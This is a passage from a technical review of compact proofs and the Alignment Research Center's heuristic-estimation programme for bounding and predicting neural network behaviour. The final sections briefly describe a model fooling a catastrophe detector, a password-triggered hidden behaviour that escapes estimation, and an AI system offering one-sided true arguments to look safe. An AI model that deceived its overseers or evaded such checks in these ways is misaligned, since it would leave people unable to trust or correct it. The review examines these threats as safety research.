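2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised version.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than that limit.

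The idealised network is a formal proxy, like VIPER's trees, but step 3 accounts for the difference between the proxy and the original network. The explanation also serves as an untrusted certificate. Wu and colleagues require the bound to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can only lower the bound.

The bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the other half. It was at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and its advantage should grow with the number of possible rearrangements. The explanation based on testing where objects go gave a bound of 0% for every network.

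When Wu and colleagues examined the networks that had failed, they found that 45 of the 100 did not follow their scheme, for instance because they left out some pairs of points. Among the other 55, the average bound was 91.7%. Wu and colleagues had learned from the failed proofs that their explanation did not fit all the networks, although every network had the features that the earlier researchers described.

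Researchers more often test an explanation by changing something inside the network and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Supporters of the explanation with the 0% bound had done this, but the results were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on a network for which that explanation cannot be true and got results in the same direction, whereas a tight bound is much harder to get by accident.

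A bound of 0% is weaker evidence, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The bound depends partly on how skillfully someone translates the informal explanation into inequalities, and a clumsy translation can give a good explanation a poor bound. The averaging trick, for example, raises the bound from 35% to 70% by using the fact that some terms barely vary, while the account of the network otherwise stays the same.

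*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) makes the general case for using compact proofs to test explanations. It draws on the qualities that philosophers look for in a scientific explanation, compares four approaches to interpretability, and finds compact proofs promising because they take many of those qualities into account. An explanation should be accurate and simple, since a complete list of a network's outputs is accurate but explains nothing, and a simple account can be wrong. The tightness of the bound reflects accuracy, and the length of the proof reflects simplicity. Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement study, so this is not an independent assessment, but the argument seems right for small networks.

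In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Wu and colleagues apply a similar standard to networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier researchers had described the MLP in such a network by listing its output for every input. Wu and colleagues object that such a list compresses nothing and becomes infeasible for larger inputs. They instead explain the MLP as numerical integration, with each of many units contributing something like a thin strip of the area under a curve. They report that this lets them bound the network's error in linear time. The result matters because the transformer that Gross and colleagues studied had no MLP.

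### Small errors that add up

Even a good explanation leaves small differences between the idealised network and the real one. Gross and colleagues call these differences structureless errors when they look like random noise and have no known pattern. A proof can't rely on such errors cancelling, so it has to cover the case where they all push in the worst direction.

The attention table is the product of four matrices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each matrix has a main part of size 10, which the explanation covers, and an unexplained remainder of size at most 1. The main parts multiply to 10,000. If every remainder adds the full 1 to its main part, the product is 11⁴ = 14,641, so the proof has to allow for an error of 46%. In the trained networks, the second-largest component of the actual attention table is less than 0.2% of the main one. When Gross and colleagues bounded the matrices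 separately, their limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the bound on accuracy useless.

In a network this small, the remedy is to multiply the matrices and examine the product, which makes the proof longer. This isn't generally possible in deep networks, because they have further steps between their matrices that depend on the input. The errors can also grow from layer to layer. If each layer can at worst double an error, an error of 0.01 can grow to 10.24 after ten layers, which is most of the 11-point lead in the earlier example, and to about 43 million after 32 layers.

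Layer normalisation can loosen the bounds further. It divides values by their standard deviation, so a proof that can't rule out nearly equal values has to allow for division by a number close to zero. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) found significantly tighter certified bounds for transformers with no layer normalisation or a modified form of it.

The more recent *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) gives some idea of how errors might grow in real language models. It proves in Lean how large an error each matrix multiplication can introduce, and applies these bounds to GPT-2 Small and Qwen3.5-2B. The combined growth factor over all layers stayed below 530 for models with up to 7 billion weights. That is far better than repeated doubling, but an error of 0.01 could still reach 5.3 if errors grow by that factor. The factor seems to come from sample inputs,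 because the paper reports how little it varied between inputs, so it is probably not a limit for every possible text. Even a limit on error growth that held for every text would not be a bound on accuracy.

### Whether worst-case bounds can scale

The networks with useful bounds have one layer and a task with an obvious right answer. Nobody seems to have proved a comparable bound for a language model in use. One obstacle is that nobody has a complete account of how a large language model works, and this may matter more than the number of possible inputs. For a one-layer network like the one that finds the largest number, the cubic proof would have around 10¹⁵ cases with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, which is large but not hopeless. Someone would also have to state formally what counts as a good output and which texts the bound covers.

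Gross and colleagues, who do not claim to have solved this problem, argue that compact proofs are hard to write because networks are hard to understand, so better interpretability should lead to better bounds. On this view, a poor bound for a large model is useful because it shows how much remains unexplained.

The objection is that worst-case bounds may stay poor however good the explanations become. Gross and colleagues themselves suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, researchers could identify every mechanism that matters in a network and still be unable to prove a useful bound, because the worst-case error from the remaining noise would be too large. A poor bound would then no longer show that the explanation was poor.

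This objection seems strong against using compact proofs as a guarantee for large models. It is weaker against using them as a test in small networks, where the noise is still manageable and a tight bound remains convincing evidence. Gross and colleagues suggest that one way forward may be to give up worst-case guarantees and settle for guarantees about how errors typically combine.

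## Heuristic arguments: estimates held to a formal standard instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a programme that gives up worst-case proof. The Center, a nonprofit, supported Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs, but it wants an explanation of a network to give a good estimate of the network's behaviour, in large part because of structureless errors. If 100 unexplained errors each have size 1 and a random sign, the size of their sum is usually around 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. The Center is looking for rules that would let a program use 10 in its calculations.

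### Independent until an argument shows otherwise

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from number theorists' habit of treating events as independent until they find a reason not to. A random number below *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. How often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime is extremely hard to calculate, but if the two events were independent, the probability would be about 1/(ln *N*)², and there would be infinitely many such pairs. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many prime pairs *x* and *x* + 1, which is wrong because one of the two numbers is always even, so number theorists have to drop the assumption in that case. For *x* and *x* + 2, all known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%.

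The presumption of independence turns this habit into a rule. If we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages, and we revise the estimate when an argument reveals a connection.

Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are random bits, each 1 with probability 1/2. "*a* and *b*" holds with probability 1/4, and so does "*b* and *c*". The default estimate that both hold is therefore 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But the two statements share *b*, and the covariance measures the effect. (The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.) We can find it step by step:

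- *b* has a covariance of 1/4 with itself.
- *a* is 1/2 on average, so "*a* and *b*" has a covariance of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 with *b*.
- *c* is also 1/2 on average, so "*a* and *b*" has a covariance of 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16 with "*b* and *c*".

Adding 1/16 to the default gives 1/8, which is the exact probability because both statements hold only if all three bits are 1. A person can see this answer at once, but a program can apply the same steps to a circuit with millions of parts.

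Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), mentions examples about Fermat's Last Theorem and Conway's Game of Life, but finds little earlier work on the rules such arguments should follow.

### What a good estimator must obey

A heuristic estimator is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. A proof checker stays silent until someone supplies a valid proof, whereas an estimator always returns a number, even with no arguments at all. Nobody can check a single guess against the truth if the truth is unknown, so the formal standard has to govern how the guesses fit together. Christiano and colleagues ask for six properties:

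1. The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates (linearity).
3. If someone can prove that a quantity is never negative, there is an argument that keeps its estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives (respect for proofs).
4. Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
5. The order of the arguments and any repetitions change nothing.
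6. Without a reason to think two quantities are related, the estimator presumes that they are independent.

The fourth and sixth are still informal, because nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or counts as a reason.

Simple candidates are easy to rule out. One returns the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose nothing can be proved about *A* and *B* except that each is 0 or 1. Exactly one of four combinations holds: both are 1, only *A* is, only *B* is, or neither is. The midpoint estimate for each combination is 1/2, so the four estimates add up to 2 instead of 1, which violates linearity.

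The best candidate in the 2022 paper is cumulant propagation. It works through a calculation one step at a time, as in the example with three bits, and tracks averages, covariances and higher cumulants. A third-order cumulant measures how three quantities vary together beyond what their covariances explain. An argument is a list of the cumulants worth tracking, and the program sets all others to 0.

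Cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose *X*, *Y* and *Z* each have average 0 and variance 1, and the covariance is 0.9 both for *X* and *Y* and for *Y* and *Z*. If the covariance of *X* and *Z* is not listed, the program sets it to 0 and estimates the average of (*X* − 2*Y* + *Z*)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, even though a square is never negative. Replacing every negative estimate of this kind with 0 throws away information, and the simple form of this fix breaks linearity. Here, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 is a better guess for the missing covariance and gives an average of 0.42. For higher cumulants, Christiano and colleagues knew of no repair that avoids exponential computation.

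They knew of no estimator with all six properties. They also show that two other desirable properties are impossible. First, no estimator can reach certainty about every true statement. The proof resembles Gödel's and uses a sentence that refers to the estimator itself. Second, no estimator's estimates can improve with every valid argument. If three unknown numbers are each 1 or −1, the default estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is 1 moves the estimate to 1, which is further from the true sum of −1 if the other two are −1.

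Christiano and colleagues use their own definition of "sound". An estimator is sound if, whenever an argument makes a true statement look impossible, some further argument makes it look plausible again. They expect soundness in this sense to be difficult or impossible to prove for any interesting estimator.

*Research update*, a later post, works towards a law of iterated expectations for heuristic estimators. In ordinary probability, the law is that the present estimate equals the average of the estimates that new information might lead to, so nobody can predict which way the estimate will move. The post's example is the sum of the sixth digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no arguments, each digit is estimated as 4.5, so the estimate of the sum is 90. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 raises this to 90.5, and another showing that the second is 4 brings it back to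 90. The law holds here, because the ten possible values of the first digit would give estimates from 85.5 to 94.5, which average 90. For arguments in general, an estimator would have to estimate its own future estimates, and what the law should require then is much less clear.

### Whether surprising facts have reasons

The programme depends on surprising facts having explanations. If a network behaved in a surprising way for no reason that anyone could write down, no argument would correct the default estimate of its behaviour. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal principle of this kind, that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* tests it on Chebyshev's bias, the fact that primes of the form 4*k* + 3 are, in a sense, more common than primes of the form 4*k* + 1. The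 bias has a good heuristic explanation, although the known proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann Hypothesis.

The Center made the principle precise for reversible circuits, which map each string of bits to a string of the same length and never give two inputs the same output. A circuit on 3*n* bits has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output that also ends in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and in a typical random circuit about 1,024 of them should give an output that does too. The chance that none does is around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. It would therefore be an outrageous coincidence for a circuit to have property *P*, unless something about its structure explained it.

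The computational no-coincidence conjecture claims that there is a fast program, the verifier, that receives a circuit and a string of advice and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property *P*, some advice makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice serves as an explanation, but it need not be a proof, because the verifier may also accept some circuits without the property. Jacob Hilton, the Center's head of research, has discussed why the figure is 99% rather than 100%. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would imply that NP equals co-NP. Every propositional formula with no solution would then have a short certificate of that fact, which most computer scientists doubt.

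To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show that circuits can have the property for no reason that short advice can convey, so that any verifier that accepts all of them also accepts many random ones. Disguising a circuit's structure with cryptography would not be enough, because the advice could include the secret. A refutation would also prove that NP does not equal co-NP, which is a famous open problem. If the two were equal, the verifier could check a real proof, and the conjecture would be true as long as property *P* is rare. A realistic refutation would therefore have to rest on an unproved assumption. Hilton thinks the Center would also have to abandon the conjecture if more than a tiny fraction of random circuits turned out to have the property, because it would no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

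*A computational no-coincidence principle* calls belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for the Center's agenda. The conjecture can be useful without holding for every mathematical object. In *refuting NCP*, awestover expects such principles to hold for many compressible systems, but not in general. Trained networks might well be among those compressible systems, since training gives them a great deal of structure.

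*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* argues that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture, combined with an additional plausible assumption, implies much stronger versions. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, look for a neural equivalent of the random circuit. They prove that a very wide network with random weights has nearly independent outputs exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 on normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets both conditions, but ReLU is never negative, so its average of about 0.4 must first be subtracted.

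### Estimating rare outputs

A test on a million inputs will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a billion, but a service that answers many billions of requests will run into it. Gabriel Wu and Hilton studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often a small transformer's top prediction would be a particular, very unlikely token, on inputs from eight distributions, including English text, Spanish text and hexadecimal characters.

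"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two approaches. The first extrapolates from ordinary runs. Its better version, QLD, uses the presumption of independence. It splits the network's internal state into two parts and treats them as independent, so that 1,000 runs yield a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output. The second approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and corrects for the search by reweighting them, so an input 1,000 times as common in the search as in the original distribution counts a thousandth as much. The paper tests two importance sampling methods. ITGIS adjusts each position in the text separately, while MHIS moves from one promising text to the next by small random changes.

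The table gives the average error over the eight distributions for two of the models. Lower is better.

| Method | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every output | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Extrapolation, simple version (GLD) | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| Extrapolation, QLD | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Importance sampling, ITGIS | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| Importance sampling, MHIS | 3.29 | 3.16 |

Importance sampling had the lowest error in all 16 combinations of model and distribution, but the best version varied. On hexadecimal characters in the second model, the error was 1.99 for MHIS and 6.80 for ITGIS. In an October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that methods that use the network's internals still beat naive sampling.

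This is a mixed result for the Center's programme. Presuming independence helped, but searching for actual examples helped more, and such a search reveals little about why the output occurs. The search can also fail completely when a long random password triggers a hidden behaviour. If it never comes close to the password, the estimate will be that the behaviour practically never happens. QLD has no better chance if the password leaves no trace in ordinary runs.

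*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem in trained transformers. Its method samples the network's internal activations and moves step by step towards the rare event. The paper stresses that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center set itself a clearer target, the matching sampling principle, which Eric Neyman proposes in *Competing with sampling*. Under this principle, every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The estimator must be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces the average from the network's structure instead of inferring it from examples.

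Neyman says he has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but he gives an extreme example. Suppose the default estimate of a network's average output is 0, and the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible ones. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it uses the default of 0 for the untested inputs when there is no reason yet to think they are similar. It may give 1 only after someone explains why the network always returns 1.

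Understanding a model can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a probability. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to detect it, while three million runs are enough to estimate the conditions separately and multiply. In other cases, understanding helps little. If the output depends on ten bits through a table of 1,024 random entries, an estimator that has time to check 512 entries does only slightly better than 512 random samples. The principle therefore requires only that the estimator match sampling in the worst case. Neyman hopes that a method that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have plenty of structure.

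An explanation could satisfy the first version of the principle by stating the answer. In the revised version, the network therefore takes a second input, chosen at random, and the estimates must be good on average over that input. The explanation then cannot list all the answers in advance.

By the end of 2025, the Center had reported an algorithm that competes with sampling at estimating the probability that a random direction lies on the right side of every plane in a random set. The same approach works for estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random propositional formula. For neural networks, the Center used cumulant propagation. In a network *n* units wide, it tracks cumulants up to order *d*, the largest whole number for which *n*^*d* is less than the sample budget. For a width of 256 and a budget of 100,000 samples, that means tracking averages and covariances. Third-order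 cumulants require a budget above about 16.8 million samples.

Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, presents the finished method for estimating a network's average outputs without running it. For wide networks without attention, with random weights and normally distributed inputs, the method is more accurate than sampling, both in theory and in practice. jamesrahenry's *Predicting a network without running* describes a public contest that the Center has built around this task. Entrants must predict the average of each of a random network's 256 outputs within a strict limit on computation, for prizes totaling more than $150,000.

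These networks are untrained and compute nothing useful. The Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and training to the remaining steps, on which it has made only a little progress. In 2025, Neyman reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer, but thought the eventual algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. He listed narrow networks, transformers and recurrent networks as open even with random weights. According to a comment on *ARC progress update*, another copy of his post, many of the mathematical series involved never converge, which begins to matter when the compute budget is large and the required precision high. Sampling could overtake the method there because it keeps improving with every additional run.

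In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center also released *AlgZoo*, a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the Center more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, according to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*. Gross and colleagues proved useful bounds for a much larger network, but the Center's standard for full understanding is stricter. Language models have billions of parameters, so this work is still at an early stage. In August 2026, in *Returning to ARC*, the Center's executive director called its research agenda "an ambitious bet".

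### What an estimate cannot promise

Later discoveries can overturn a heuristic estimate but not a proof. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. If sums of two cubes and single cubes were independent of each other, *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ should have infinitely many solutions, though very thinly spread, with about three among numbers up to a million. The estimated probability of at least one solution is therefore 100%. A search up to a million finds none, which should happen only about 5% of the time under that assumption. Adding one argument lowers the estimate from 100% to 0: every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

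For fourth powers, the initial estimate is a 2.8% chance of a solution. Checking a small case lowers it to 2.3%, and allowing for common factors lowers it to 1.4%. The uneven spacing of fourth powers raises it to 1.7%, and their remainders on division by 5 raise it to 2.2%. All four arguments are reasonable, but together they hardly change the estimate, even though mathematicians have known for centuries that there is no solution. The percentages express only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone has overlooked an argument.

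An estimate also can't rule out failure on any particular input. If a model fails on a random text of 100 word pieces with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, it still fails on 10⁴⁸² of the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts, and an attacker needs to find only one. By contrast, Katz and colleagues proved that no input in the region could make the aircraft networks produce the wrong advisory.

The Center proposes looking for dangerous inputs during training. In Neyman's description, one process adjusts the distribution of inputs to make catastrophes as likely as possible, while another adjusts the model to make them rarer. The scheme needs an estimate of the probability of catastrophe at every step, which sampling cannot supply when catastrophes are rare. It also needs a program that recognises a catastrophe, and Neyman concedes that a model cleverer than that program could fool it. Training against an estimate can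 also favour models whose danger is underestimated over models that are safe. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the current form of the agenda.

### Why not insist on proof

Christiano and colleagues answer that some true statements may have no proof. A complicated rule might assign 0 or 1 to every whole number without any visible pattern. It is then almost certain that, for every *N* above 100, more than 1% of the first *N* values are 1s. A proof would have to use some structure in the rule, and if there is none, the statement is probably true but unprovable. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this situation is normal and that mathematicians notice it less because they choose problems with structure.

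Running a finite network on every possible input would in principle prove a claim about its behaviour, but for a language model that proof would be far too long to use. A shorter proof would have to rule out every unexpected way the network's weights could combine to make the claim false. Christiano and colleagues compare this with gas molecules in a box. We can estimate how the molecules spread by treating them as independent, but proving the estimate accurate would require showing that nothing as organised as life ever arises among them.

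This seems a good reason to accept less than proof for large networks, but it doesn't show that heuristic estimates are the right substitute. Christiano and colleagues admit that seeing a circuit return 1 on 1,000 random inputs is more convincing than a heuristic argument that it nearly always returns 1, because random sampling carries no risk of overlooking a key consideration. Randomized smoothing relies on this same advantage of sampling. The case for heuristic estimates is therefore strongest for events too rare to sample and for situations nobody can sample yet.

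### Arguments chosen to mislead

A heuristic estimate can depend heavily on who chose the arguments for it, whereas a proof is equally good no matter who supplies it. Suppose we want to estimate the sum of 1,000 unknown numbers, 500 of which are 1 and 500 of which are −1, and each argument reveals one number. The default estimate of 0 is exactly right, but someone who reveals only the 500 positive numbers moves it to 500 without making any false claims.

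Letting an opponent reply does not solve the problem. Suppose 100 numbers are 2 and 200 are −1, so that the sum is again 0. Two sides take turns revealing numbers, one always choosing a 2 and the other a −1. After 100 turns each, the estimate is 200 − 100 = 100, and it returns to 0 only when the second side has revealed its remaining 100 numbers. Christiano and colleagues construct infinite sums for which such a debate drives the estimate towards infinity although the true value is finite. They think this happens only with badly behaved quantities, and say that otherwise it would call the whole project into question.

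An AI system could exploit this to look safe by supplying true but one-sided arguments about itself. Under the Center's current plan, a separate algorithm, rather than the AI system, would build the explanation by observing training as it proceeds, using no more compute than the training itself. Nobody has such an algorithm for a realistic network, and the estimator would have to accept its explanations without checking them. Neyman defends accepting them unchecked with an example in which training tries many random networks and keeps one that has an unusual average purely by luck. The explaining algorithm can detect that this happened but has no short way to prove it.

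He also considers requiring explanations that the estimator can verify. The running time would then grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so it could be a billion times as long for a model with a billion parameters. Without verification, the explaining algorithm is part of the trusted base. A wrong explanation could then make a dangerous model look safe, whereas in Wu and colleagues' proofs it only lowered the bound.
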